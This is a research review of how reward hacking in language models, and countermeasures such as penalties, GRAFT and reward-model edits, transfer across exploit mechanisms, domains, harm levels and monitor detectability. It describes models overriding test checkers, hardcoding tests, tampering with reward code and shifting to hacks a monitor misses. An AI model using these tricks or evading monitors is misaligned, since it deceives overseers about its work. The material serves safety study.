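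- A validator that always returns true does much the same job as patching the comparison functions to return true, which is a trained type. If the two belong together, only the self-supplied test cases remain, at 24 of 583, or 4 percent.

Under each of these codings, most of the test problems involve an exploit from a family that also appears in training. The results are therefore good evidence that hacking spreads to new exploits within families the model was trained on, but much weaker evidence that it spreads to new families. The pooled rates don't give better evidence of spread to new families, because they mix the honor-system types with everything else.

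The order in which exploits appeared is a reason not to rely too heavily on the families. Three of the four late types (the helper module, the call stack and the tracing hook) belong to the leaked-answer family, which has four siblings and 234 problems in training. The fourth, the self-supplied validator, has no sibling. EleutherAI observes that the late types generally involve more complicated exploits, so the difficulty of an exploit may matter more than its resemblance to a trained one, though this is a guess based on only four late types.

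A stricter split needs no new problems. An experimenter could hold out all 458 problems in the leaked-answer family for testing and train on the other 799, then do the same with the bypass family. If the held-out rates stayed near those in the later study, the evidence of broad spread would be considerably stronger. The other three families, with 56 to 120 problems each, are rather small to hold out alone. EleutherAI's concern about the split was instead that all the problems shared a style and format.

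### Countermeasures tested on other mechanisms

Both djinn studies measure how much hacking transfers. EleutherAI lists suppression among the library's intended uses, but neither study tested a countermeasure.

Few published experiments build a countermeasure on some mechanisms and test it on others. Researchers more often test a countermeasure on the same exploit they built it on, or use one that isn't based on any particular exploit. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding problems where the models could rewrite the function that tested their code. The countermeasure reduced the credit for attempts in which the model's internal activations pointed towards the concept of taking a shortcut. Wu and Tang derived that direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, so the method might well work on other exploits. But they trained and tested on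 the same exploit, rewriting the test function.

*Character training*, which instils a set of values in a model, is even less tied to a mechanism. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that it did not prevent GPT-OSS 20B from hacking after reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. It steers a model's activations away from a direction found in coding attempts, and it also reduced hacking on text tasks. But the text tasks changed the domain along with the exploit, and the steering acts while the model is answering, without changing its training.

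#### A penalty on one of three hacks

The clearest evidence on suppression across mechanisms comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues designed. On every prompt, the model could cheat by replacing the test function with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the puzzle in the solution file to an easier one and solving that. A monitor flagged every hack that replaced the test function and no others.

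The unflagged hacks were held out from the countermeasure but not from training, where the model could try them and earn reward for them throughout. In djinn, the test exploits never appear in training. Ward and colleagues' design is a harder test of a countermeasure, because a model that loses one exploit can search for another. It also resembles the situation of a developer whose monitor covers only some of the exploits in an environment.

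The model started with a 4.7 percent hack rate because Ward and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on data that included some hacks. With plain reinforcement learning, it came to use always-passing tests in most attempts. With a penalty on flagged attempts, it never used these tests, but it deleted the number check in about 26 percent of attempts. The monitor missed these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have seen a hack rate of zero. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

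Both exploits in this exchange overwrite the comparison code and need the same access, so several of the taxonomies in the previous section would put them in one type. Even so, the penalty did not carry over from one to the other. However, Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors in which penalties push a model towards unflagged hacks, and they did not measure how often that happens elsewhere. Their monitors were also simple rules, and a language model acting as judge might have flagged the deleted check as well.

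#### Isolating the hack in a removable part

Ward and colleagues' own countermeasure, GRAFT, adds two small groups of new neurons, RETAIN and FORGET, to a frozen model. Both groups are active while the model attempts the puzzle. If the monitor flags an attempt, only FORGET is trained on it. Otherwise, both groups are. Alongside the puzzles, RETAIN is also trained alone on ordinary LeetCode programming problems, in an environment where hacking is not possible. After training, the developer deletes FORGET. Because GRAFT doesn't change the reward, a flagged hack still earns full reward, and the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor.

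With FORGET still in place, the trained model used always-passing tests in up to 38 percent of attempts. With FORGET deleted, it hacked less than before training (1.6 percent across all hack types, compared with 4.7 percent) and solved more puzzles honestly. A version that ignored the monitor and let both groups learn from every attempt still hacked in roughly 22 percent of attempts after the same deletion.

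GRAFT was built on one hack, and the other two never developed during training. Ward and colleagues' explanation for this environment is that the full model was already earning its reward from always-passing tests, so training put little pressure on it to try anything else. GRAFT therefore prevented the switch that the penalty had caused, rather than removing three hacks. The experiment can't show whether deleting FORGET would also have removed a habit of deleting the number check, because the model had no such habit.

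A follow-up test comes closer to answering that. Ward and colleagues gave the puzzle-trained models LeetCode problems in a hackable version of the same two-file format. Here a model can hardcode the expected answers of the visible test, an exploit that the puzzle doesn't allow. The table gives the percentage of attempts that used hardcoding and the percentage that used always-passing tests.

| Model | Hardcoding | Always-passing tests |
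|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on always-passing tests | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| GRAFT, FORGET in place | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| GRAFT, FORGET deleted | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| GRAFT without the monitor, FORGET deleted | 19.1 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary LeetCode training only | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Learning to hack the puzzle more than tripled hardcoding, so hacking transferred to a mechanism the model had not practised. The penalty nearly eliminated always-passing tests on the new problems, so its effect on the exploit it targeted carried over to a new environment. Its effect on hardcoding was too small to distinguish from noise, with a standard error of about 10 points on the 28.8 percent. A tester would have called the penalty a success after holding out only the environment, but a failure after holding out the mechanism.

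Deleting FORGET brought hardcoding back to about the starting level, which suggests that FORGET had absorbed a broader tendency to cheat than the monitor's narrow rule described. But honest practice on the same kind of task could also account for much of GRAFT's low rate. RETAIN had trained on honest LeetCode problems, and the model that trained only on those hardcoded as rarely as GRAFT and solved more of the problems. The monitor probably contributed something, since the version without it hardcoded in 19.1 percent of attempts. A GRAFT model trained with no LeetCode problems would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

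Hacking also didn't spread reliably. Ward and colleagues tried five versions of the prompts that differed more from the puzzle's format. In four of them, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, so there was no increase in hacking for the deletion to remove.

Two further experiments by Ward and colleagues do not split exploits by mechanism, although they may appear to. In one of six toy environments, a tiny model earns extra reward for adding an intensifier to its answer, and the monitor catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". When penalized, the model learned to write "indeed" constantly. The rewarded trick is the same whichever word the model uses, so the words differ only in surface form. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a 32B model on coding transcripts, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random fifth of the hacks. When prompted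 to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model cheated roughly 30 percent of the time. A random sample will contain most of the common exploits, so this experiment tests the effect of missing labels and not how the method handles unfamiliar mechanisms.

#### Editing a reward model

Another kind of countermeasure changes the grader. When a task has no tests to run, developers often score answers with a reward model, a language model trained to give better answers higher scores. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of answers, covering 13 subcategories of flaw. Each pair has a good answer and a "hacked" one that looks equally polished but contains a planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each of eight reward models, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four subcategories on which that model did worst, all from law, policy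 and compliance. They found the directions in the model's activations that separated hacked answers from good ones in those subcategories, then subtracted them from the final layer that computes the score.

The edited models preferred the good answer more often in the subcategories used for the edit, with gains of 15 to 36 percentage points depending on the model. In the other subcategories, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4 and averaged about one point, so the fix hardly spread. Liu and colleagues present the figures for these other subcategories as a check that the edit does no damage, not as a test of whether the fix spreads.

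The choice of subcategories makes the comparison uneven. Each model was edited on the subcategories where it did worst, which had the most room to improve. On the others, the models already chose the good answer in 72 to 91 percent of pairs. Many of the others also came from general-purpose questions, so part of the test was in a different domain. No language model was trained against the edited scorers, so the figures measure only detection.

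## Holding out exploits by task domain

Splitting by domain means training a countermeasure on one kind of task and testing it on another. For example, a developer might penalise cheating in coding environments, then check whether the model still flatters users, pads its summaries or tampers with a chess game. This is useful because code and arithmetic are convenient for reinforcement learning, since a program can check them, but people use the finished model for many tasks that no program can check.

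Changing the domain usually changes the mechanism too, because an exploit acts on a grader and different kinds of work have different graders. A model may be able to rewrite `test.py` in a coding task, but a person or a reward model grades an essay, and the model can exploit that grader with flattery, length and polish. If a countermeasure trained on code fails on essays, the cause could be the new domain, the new mechanism or both. Isolating the effect of the domain requires an exploit that exists in both domains, like the editable answer file that the coding task and the medical quiz shared in the eight-episode example. (A crossed design, with every mechanism in every domain, separates the two effects completely.) Few experimenters have isolated the domain, so most results described as cross-domain mix the two effects.

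### One shortcut in several school subjects

An experiment on multiple-choice questions comes close to changing only the domain. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small models on mathematics questions biased so that option A was a shortcut, then tested them on 50 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, in biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the biased questions chose A about 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent for runs trained on unbiased ones. One Qwen2.5-3B run went from 34 to 82 percent, and one Llama 3.2 3B run reached 74 percent. With 50 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so gaps this wide are unlikely to be chance.

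The subject changed, but the exploit and the question format stayed the same. Choosing A no longer earned anything, so the model was repeating a habit rather than trying to get a score. This is probably the easiest kind of transfer, because the model doesn't have to notice an opportunity in the new domain, as it would to hack an unfamiliar grader.

### Early experiments on text tasks

The 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned earlier used eight datasets of multiple-choice text questions, four for training and four for testing. The training datasets had exploits already seen in real models, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Two of the test datasets offered reward or approval for actions that affect the world, one asked the model to choose between pieces of code, and one gave it the role of an email assistant. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per training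 question, a flawed scorer picked the one it rated highest, and the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the picked answers.

The average rise was 2.6-fold, but individual rises ranged from 1 percentage point on the email assistant to 19 on code selection. The scenario and the exploit both changed between training and testing, and the experimenters deliberately made the test exploits more serious. The multiple-choice format stayed the same.

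Transfer seems to have been weaker between less similar datasets. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on sycophantic answers alone, it scored higher on every other dataset except code selection and the email assistant, the two they judged least like sycophancy. They also put 20 high-scoring examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. When the examples included written reasoning, hacking spread strongly among the four training datasets, which resemble one another, but poorly to the four test datasets.

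The experiment also shows why a domain split needs a control model fine-tuned on honest answers. That training raised the hacking rate in most settings too, perhaps because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The 2.6-fold figure compares the model before and after training. In separate runs that trained the model to imitate ready-made hacks, the experimenters compared it with the better of two baselines, one of them fine-tuned on honest answers, and found increases of 1.3 to 2 times.

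School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset, has a much wider range of training tasks. Its 1,073 short dialogues cover 35 kinds of low-stakes work, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each, the user describes how they will score the answer, for instance by counting polite phrases, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. After fine-tuning on these dialogues, GPT-4.1 played chess through a command line, where it could win by altering the game's files. It tried to do so in 94 percent of games, even without a prompt to cheat.

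The domain, the mechanism and the length of the interaction all changed between training and testing, so the 94 percent is striking evidence that an inclination to hack can transfer. But the model became less capable of hacking. When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, it succeeded in 8 percent of games, down from 27 percent before fine-tuning. A control model fine-tuned on honest dialogues had a similar problem, so training on single-turn exchanges probably made the models worse at multi-step work in general. An experimenter who counted only successful hacks could have wrongly concluded that the training made the model more honest.

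### Sycophancy, length bias and code gaming in one matrix

Beigi and colleagues tested every pairing of their three domains in a transfer matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. They trained the Hacker on one domain until it stopped improving, then measured it on all three without further training. They did the same with the Auditor and with the defence built on it. The results are for Llama-2-7B.

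The raw figures are hard to compare because the exploits start at different levels. The table therefore gives each transferred effect as a share of the effect that training on the test domain itself achieved. For example, a defence trained on length bias cut sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent, a fall of 30.3 points. A defence trained on sycophancy cut it to 38.4 percent, a fall of 34 points, so the borrowed defence achieved 89 percent of the reduction. (For length bias, the reductions are in average answer length and not in a hacking rate.)

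| Trained on | Tested on | Hacking rate before and after (%) | Share of own-domain rise | Detection AUC (own-domain AUC) | Share of own-domain reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Length bias | 8.1 → 35.2 | 61% | 0.77 (0.79) | 91% |
| Length bias | Sycophancy | 36.2 → 41.8 | 15% | 0.75 (0.82) | 89% |
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 36.2 → 58.7 | 62% | 0.62 (0.82) | 52% |
| Code gaming | Length bias | 8.1 → 31.4 | 53% | 0.59 (0.79) | 55% |
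| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 4.2 → 28.3 | 42% | 0.58 (0.84) | 31% |
| Length bias | Code gaming | 4.2 → 22.6 | 32% | 0.55 (0.84) | 23% |

Sycophancy and length bias both earn high scores from a learned scorer of text, so their mechanisms are similar even though one occurs in chat and the other in summaries. The other four rows involve code gaming, so both domain and mechanism change. Beigi and colleagues plotted the reward model's internal activations for exploitative answers and found sycophancy and length bias in nearly the same region, with code gaming in a separate cluster nearby. The Auditor uses those activations, which probably explains why it had more trouble with code.

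How far hacking spreads between domains poorly predicts how far suppression spreads. Training the Hacker on length bias raised sycophancy by only 15 percent of the own-domain rise, yet the length-bias defence reduced sycophancy almost as much as the specialist defence did. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy much more, but the code-gaming defence achieved only about half of the specialist's reduction. An experimenter who held out a domain because hacking had spread there would therefore not know whether it was an easy or a hard test of the countermeasure.

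The matrix is also asymmetric. Defences trained on code gaming achieved a little over half of the possible reduction on the two text exploits, while defences trained on those exploits achieved a quarter to a third of it on code. Which domain to hold out therefore depends on the claim being tested. Training on length bias and holding out sycophancy is an easy test, and a good result is weak evidence about other exploits. Holding out code gaming is the hardest test of the three. But a developer who trains on code because it is easy to grade, and who worries about flattery, should test transfer from code to sycophancy and can't rely on a result from the reverse direction.

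A defence borrowed from coding tasks also failed to prevent a lot of hacking. It limited sycophancy to 54.8 percent, but the rate was 36.2 percent before any reinforcement learning.

A defence trained on all three domains nearly matched the three specialists, with 39.2 percent sycophancy, answers averaging 165 tokens and 21.4 percent code gaming. A developer would probably deploy that one, but it leaves no domain to test on. Training on two domains and testing on the third would better approximate meeting an unknown fourth, but the matrix has no such rows. It does include a Hacker trained on all three domains, which Beigi and colleagues describe as hacking more than any Hacker trained on one. Their figures support this only for length bias (78.1 against 52.3 percent), since its sycophancy and code gaming were slightly below those of the single-domain Hackers.

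### Training on varied coding exploits

In 2026, two researchers used reinforcement learning to train two large open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Unlike models in some earlier work, these received no documents describing the hacks beforehand and had to find them on their own. The researchers designed many of the environments so that no single trick would always work, but GPT-OSS sometimes found one that did. In one environment with protected tests, it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success.

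Both models learned to hack in training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The researchers then tried them on environments left out of training. Some were still coding tasks, where mainly the mechanism changed. Others, including the chess game, a maze and the dialogues of School of Reward Hacks, changed the domain as well. Overall, the trained models tried to hack much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often, but the gains were uneven. In one held-out environment, the researchers expected the model to speed up a parallel computation by taking more processors than it was allowed. Its hacking there rose steadily during training, but mostly by computing the results before the timer started. It failed in another environment that resembled the training ones and that the researchers had expected to be easy.

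The researchers think the models learned a set of transferable tricks, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, and only a slight preference for using them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, but the gains were large in environments similar to the training ones and weak in less similar ones.

They also give several other explanations:

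- **Narrow training.** Nearly all the environments involved software, and the models hacked much more often there than elsewhere. Against this, hacking also rose on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks.
- **Weak training.** The runs may have been too short or badly tuned. Kimi was harder to train and never found the hacks in one software-repair environment.
- **Limited ability.** The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, or misunderstood what the environment would reward.
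- **Little exploration.** Training included a slight penalty for long outputs, which may have discouraged the models from looking around.

The last two weaken the argument from uneven gains, because a model with a general drive for reward would also show uneven gains if it were bad at finding openings. A hacking rate is the product of two rates: how often the model finds an opening and how often it uses one it has found. In the maze, the models could read the file containing the reward function. They rarely looked for it, but they exploited it successfully the few times they did. This result is about as consistent with a model that is willing to cheat but doesn't search much as with one that has only learned some tricks.

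Hints like those in EleutherAI's djinn problems would help to distinguish the two explanations. If hacking became common in every held-out domain once the prompt pointed towards the exploit, the model would have a general inclination to hack, limited mainly by the difficulty of finding exploits. If hacking stayed uneven, it would be more likely that the model had learned particular tricks. The difference matters for countermeasures, because one that only discouraged exploration would reduce hacking in the maze without making the model less willing to cheat.

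A single measurement in the new domain can also miss a delayed effect. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with four "vulnerability games": harmful requests in different writing styles, self-graded answers with occasional audits, summaries scored by word overlap, and code submitted alongside an editable score field. The domain and the mechanism change together from game to game. An exploit learned in one game generally worked at once in another and also helped the model discover the next exploit sooner, although the article gives no figures. A countermeasure could therefore pass a test in the held-out domain at first and fail after further training there. To check for this, an experimenter would have to continue training in the held-out domain and record how long the first hacks take to appear.

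### From an arithmetic puzzle to programming

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether hacking learned on their arithmetic puzzle would spread to ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The model still receives a solution file and a test file under a very similar prompt, but the exploit they report changes from overriding the checker to hardcoding the visible tests.

The model received up to three tests per problem. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, classified a solution that passed them as a hack if it copied values from the tests or returned a constant. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that were hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On the harder LeetCode problems, the three models tested ended between 10 and 14 percent.

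Because the rate counts only solutions that pass, it also rises if the model gets worse at honest programming. That can't explain much of a jump from 3 to 38 percent, since honest passes would have had to fall by about 95 percent if the number of hacks stayed the same. A bigger concern is that the judge was instructed to look for copied values and constant answers, so it was bound to report hardcoding and may have missed other exploits. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit the reward, not just one technique. The evidence supports a spread beyond the trained technique, but both tasks involve Python files, and the researchers say that generalization beyond code remains an open question.

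Khalifa and colleagues then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of every hacked attempt at the puzzle. This also reduced hacking on the new problems, and larger penalties reduced it further, to as little as 15 percent on HumanEval and 3 percent on LeetCode. Ward and colleagues' penalty, which covered only one of the puzzle's three hacks, had left hardcoding on LeetCode almost unchanged. Coverage probably explains much of the difference, because penalizing every hack left the model much less cheating to practise and carry over. How well a penalty transfers to a new domain may therefore depend on how much hacking it missed in the old one.

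Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly invites the exploit so that the model associates the exploit with the invitation. They added two sentences saying that the environment had a loophole and that overriding the checking function would make the test pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both hacked in nearly every attempt during training. Hacking almost disappeared when the experimenters removed the two sentences at test time.

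The domain, files and available exploits were the same in both conditions. If two sentences can change a hacking rate from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero, a low rate in a held-out domain may only mean that the new prompt lacks some cue the model had learned to respond to. An experimenter who trains on code with such a notice and tests on essays without it can't tell whether the change of domain caused the drop in hacking. Testing in the training domain without the notice, and in the new domain with it, would show which change mattered.

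### Keeping the test domain out of the tuning

A domain is held out only if the experimenter made no choices by looking at it. Meek and colleagues took 400 text tasks from School of Reward Hacks to test steering vectors they had found in code. The model's activations had a different distribution on these tasks, so the researchers used 91 of them to choose new thresholds for when to steer, and tested on the other 309. They also made additional steering vectors tailored to the new task. Some of the reductions in hacking came from the original vectors, so the directions found in code did transfer, but the thresholds had to be chosen again using examples from the new domain. A developer would have no such examples for a domain that nobody anticipated.

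Liu and colleagues went further and reserved whole categories for testing. They split their 784 law, policy and compliance pairs into sets for building the edit, choosing its strength and testing it, but used none of their 419 general-purpose pairs to build it. The general-purpose pairs contain answers to a slightly different question from the one asked, or polished writing that hides errors, so both their subject matter and their flaws differ from those used to build the edit.

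The results for the two reserved categories differ, which an average over both would have hidden. Averaged over the eight reward models, the preference for the good answer rose by 5.7 points on off-topic answers and fell by 1.1 points on polished but faulty ones. Most of the off-topic gain came from two models, RM-Mistral and the smallest Skywork model, which gained 18.1 and 16.8 points. Before the edit, each had picked the good answer in only about half of the off-topic pairs.

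Liu and colleagues also claim that their edits transfer to RM-Bench, an outside benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Seven of the eight models improved on it, one of them by more than 20 points. However, they chose each model's edit strength partly by its RM-Bench score, because too strong an edit can damage a reward model's general judgement. RM-Bench was therefore no longer a held-out domain, and the gains there are weaker evidence than the smaller gains on the 419 reserved pairs.

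Quan and colleagues tested a detector on an entire held-out data source, School of Reward Hacks, so the tasks, exploits and writing style all changed together. They trained a model on their other sources to state the probability p that an answer was a hack, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was labeled a hack and 0 otherwise. On the held-out source, the trained model's AUC was 0.018 higher than the untrained model's. A simpler form of training, in which the model answered with a single token, had made detection on that source worse. The gain comes from one held-out source and one training run, and Quan and colleagues say that establishing a general advantage would take more of both.

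## Holding out the more serious or harder-to-detect exploits

The exploits that developers notice, and so can train against, are probably not representative. A deleted test shows up in a log of file changes, but an oversimplified program that happens to pass the tests can look like an honest attempt. Training also tends to happen in sandboxes, where cheating does little damage, while the finished model may do work where cheating does more. Developers therefore train the countermeasure on conspicuous and mostly harmless exploits, although they care more about hidden or harmful ones.

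Two kinds of split imitate this gap. Splitting by severity means training on milder exploits and holding out more serious ones. Splitting by detectability means training on exploits that a monitor usually catches and holding out those it usually misses.

### A curriculum that ended in reward tampering

The early experiment on severity is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 without harmlessness training on a series of environments in which the available hack became steadily more serious and complex. In the first, the model could raise its score by echoing the user's political views. Later it could flatter the user, and then alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. They held the last environment out of training. In it, the model could rewrite the code that computed its own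 reward, which they call reward tampering.

The trained model overwrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14 percent). The starting model never did so in 100,000 trials, where the trained model's rate would have produced about 137 cases. The effect is therefore small but not due to chance.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to exploit the early environments. This reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it, and harmlessness training during the curriculum did not prevent it either. Suppression transferred partly from mild exploits to a serious one. The task and the mechanism changed at every step along with the severity, so we can't tell which difference limited the transfer. The model had also already learned the whole curriculum, so the experiment tested removing a habit rather than preventing one.

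Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated Denison and colleagues' experiment as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, mainly because such a curriculum may never arise naturally, which seems fair. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that exploiting a metric can escalate spontaneously into much worse behaviour. Denison and colleagues designed the curriculum themselves, so their experiment is weak evidence that the escalation is spontaneous.

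A rate this low also makes countermeasures hard to test. At 0.14 percent, about a quarter of 1,000-trial runs would contain no reward tampering even without a countermeasure.

### From minor harm to serious harm

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) measures severity as harm to people, and reports far higher rates. A language model wrote its 8,993 tasks. Each is a single prompt that gives the tested model a job, explains how the reward is calculated, lists the available commands and makes clear that the hack is unethical or forbidden. The model answers once, with a list of commands, and a program checks whether it earned a high reward through bad behaviour that went uncaught.

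The tasks have five levels of harm:

| Level | Typical financial cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very minor | under $5 | sending a few phone users an unwanted notification |
| Minor | $5 to $50 | a forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes |
| Moderate | $100 to $5,000 | significant damage to a car |
| Serious | $10,000 to $1 million | forging an eviction notice and using it |
| Very serious | over $1 million | killing someone |

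The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on about 750 very minor tasks, each with one example answer that earned the maximum reward, by hacking where possible. They tested the models on very serious tasks. Some tasks also included oversight, a check that heavily penalizes the model if it detects the hack.

When half of the training tasks had oversight, GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacking on very serious tasks with oversight rose from 28 to 78 percent. When none had oversight, it rose from 23 to 50 percent. Both starting rates are for the same untrained model, and sampling error could explain the difference, since each test had about 300 hackable tasks. The second result concerns detectability as well as severity, because the model trained only on tasks without oversight but then hacked successfully more often on tasks with it. GPT-4.1 mini showed a smaller rise in the first condition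 and no significant change in the second.

Fine-tuning by itself didn't cause the increase, at least in the smaller model. GPT-4.1 mini hacked less after training only on tasks where hacking could not earn extra reward. A bigger worry is that the test tasks share their structure and origin with the training tasks, so they may be easier to generalize to than real high-stakes work. The harm is also fictional, and the model may treat it that way. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 reason aloud, it described the scenario as a simulation or a test in 8 of 25 responses.

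The researchers suggest two reasons why their rates are much higher than the 0.14 percent that Denison and colleagues reported. Their tasks are more varied, and their models imitated ready-made hacks, while Denison and colleagues started from a model that didn't hack and relied on reinforcement learning. The prompts also spell out how the reward is calculated, which makes the opportunity to hack it hard to miss.

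These results all concern the transfer of hacking, because the experiment included no countermeasure. The dataset could also be used to test one, by penalizing hacks on the very minor tasks and then measuring hacking on the very serious ones. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would be poor models to start from, because even without fine-tuning they hacked on fewer than 10 percent of the very serious tasks with oversight.

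### How well a monitor separates hacks from honest work

The largest set of figures here on detectability comes from *Terminal Wrench*, by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026). They started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for command-line agents and added a prompt telling the agent to look for ways past the grader. They confirmed that 331 environments were hackable and collected 3,632 hacking transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, along with 2,352 honest ones. GPT-5.4 then gave each transcript a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

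AUC measures how well such scores separate hacks from honest transcripts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest transcripts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Bercovich and colleagues scored each hack in three versions:

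| Version the monitor read | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.97 | 82% |
| Explicit mentions of hacking edited out | 0.95 | 62% |
| Agent's commentary removed, actions and results kept | 0.92 | 44% |

AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of hacks the monitor missed at a 5 percent false-alarm rate rose from 18 to 56 percent. AUC averages over every threshold, including those with too many false alarms for a developer to use. The share of hacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore more useful for deciding which exploits count as hard to detect.

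Editing explicit mentions of hacking out of the commentary lowered the AUC by 0.02 overall, but by 0.04 for algorithmic simplification (a trivially simple method that happens to pass) and 0.03 for constraint loopholes (work that meets the letter of the specification but defeats its purpose). Both look a lot like honest work, so they would be the obvious categories to hold out.

A split by category would not separate the hacks cleanly, however, because the 11 categories overlap, with an average of about 1.8 labels per hack. The broadest category, programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic, covers 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks and so must overlap heavily with the others. Training on that category and holding out constraint loopholes would put many transcripts in both groups. Splitting transcripts by suspicion score avoids the overlap, but the split then depends entirely on the monitor's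 scores.

Detection also depended on which model wrote the hack. With the commentary removed, the AUC was 0.88 for Gemini's hacks and 0.95 for GPT-5.4's, so a held-out group chosen by score could contain mostly one model's hacks. Every agent had also been instructed to hack. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separates prompted from unprompted hacks, citing earlier evidence that monitors trained on prompted hacks often fail on hacks that emerge during reinforcement learning. An exploit that is easy to detect in *Terminal Wrench* might therefore be harder to detect in a real training run.

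### Suppressing the hacks a monitor misses

*Terminal Wrench* measures detection but doesn't test a countermeasure, whereas Ward and colleagues tested one. Their arithmetic puzzle, described earlier as a split by mechanism, also splits hacks by detectability, because under a penalty the model switched from the hack the monitor flagged to one it missed.

The same result held across their six toy environments. When they penalized or discarded flagged attempts, the model kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a removable part, left less hacking, both detectable and undetectable, than any other method they tried. In some of these environments the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, so GRAFT can't have worked there only by leading the model to use detectable hacks instead. This is the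 best evidence so far that suppression can spread from exploits a monitor detects to exploits it doesn't. However, the model had only 135 million parameters, and the monitors had very simple blind spots, such as a single missing word.

Ward and colleagues also used *Terminal Wrench* for their larger experiment, in which they labelled a random fifth of the hacks. They acknowledge that real monitors don't miss hacks at random. An experiment could use the same data to study the effect of detectability by labelling the fifth with the highest suspicion scores and testing on tasks where the usual hack scores low.

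### Whether the judge decides the result

Splitting exploits by severity or detectability relies on the judgment of a person or a monitor, whereas anyone can check from a log whether an agent overwrote `test.py`. A critic could reasonably say that results on these splits depend on the judge as much as on the model.

There is good evidence that how serious or detectable an exploit appears depends on the judge or detector. *Incident-Arena* (2026) grades agents' behaviour by a suspicion score from GPT-6 Astra, with "attempt" starting at 0.3 and "exploit" at 0.85, so a different judge or cut-off would move runs between groups. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a detector based on reasoning effort kept an F1 score of 0.6 on coding hacks (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while a monitor that read the model's written reasoning stayed below 0.1 on the same hacks.

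How easy a hack is to detect also depends on the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compared how often monitors caught hacks by GPT-OSS 20B and by character-trained models. The rates differed overall but were about equal on the 70 software-repository tasks that every model hacked, so the gap came mostly from which tasks each model hacked. Holding out hard-to-detect exploits could therefore amount to holding out certain tasks.

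Classifying exploits by mechanism is less objective than the complaint implies, though. Even when the facts are clear, such as whether the agent changed a file, deciding whether two exploits belong to the same type takes judgement, and the four taxonomies compared earlier group exploits differently.

A split based on detectability depends on the monitor used, which is partly desirable. A developer's own monitor determines which exploits the countermeasure learns from, so the exploits that monitor misses are the right ones to hold out. Others can reproduce the split if the experimenter publishes the monitor, its prompt and its false-alarm rate. The result applies to that monitor, and a better one would call for a new test.

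Severity has no such defence, so it needs outside checks. In the low-harm experiment, two contractors rated a sample of the tasks on the five-level scale, from 1 (very minor) to 5 (very serious). The tasks meant to be very minor averaged 2.2, and those meant to be very serious averaged 4.1, although two of the 15 tasks in the second group were rated minor. The gap was still wide, but the experiment tested a step from minor to serious harm, which is smaller than intended.

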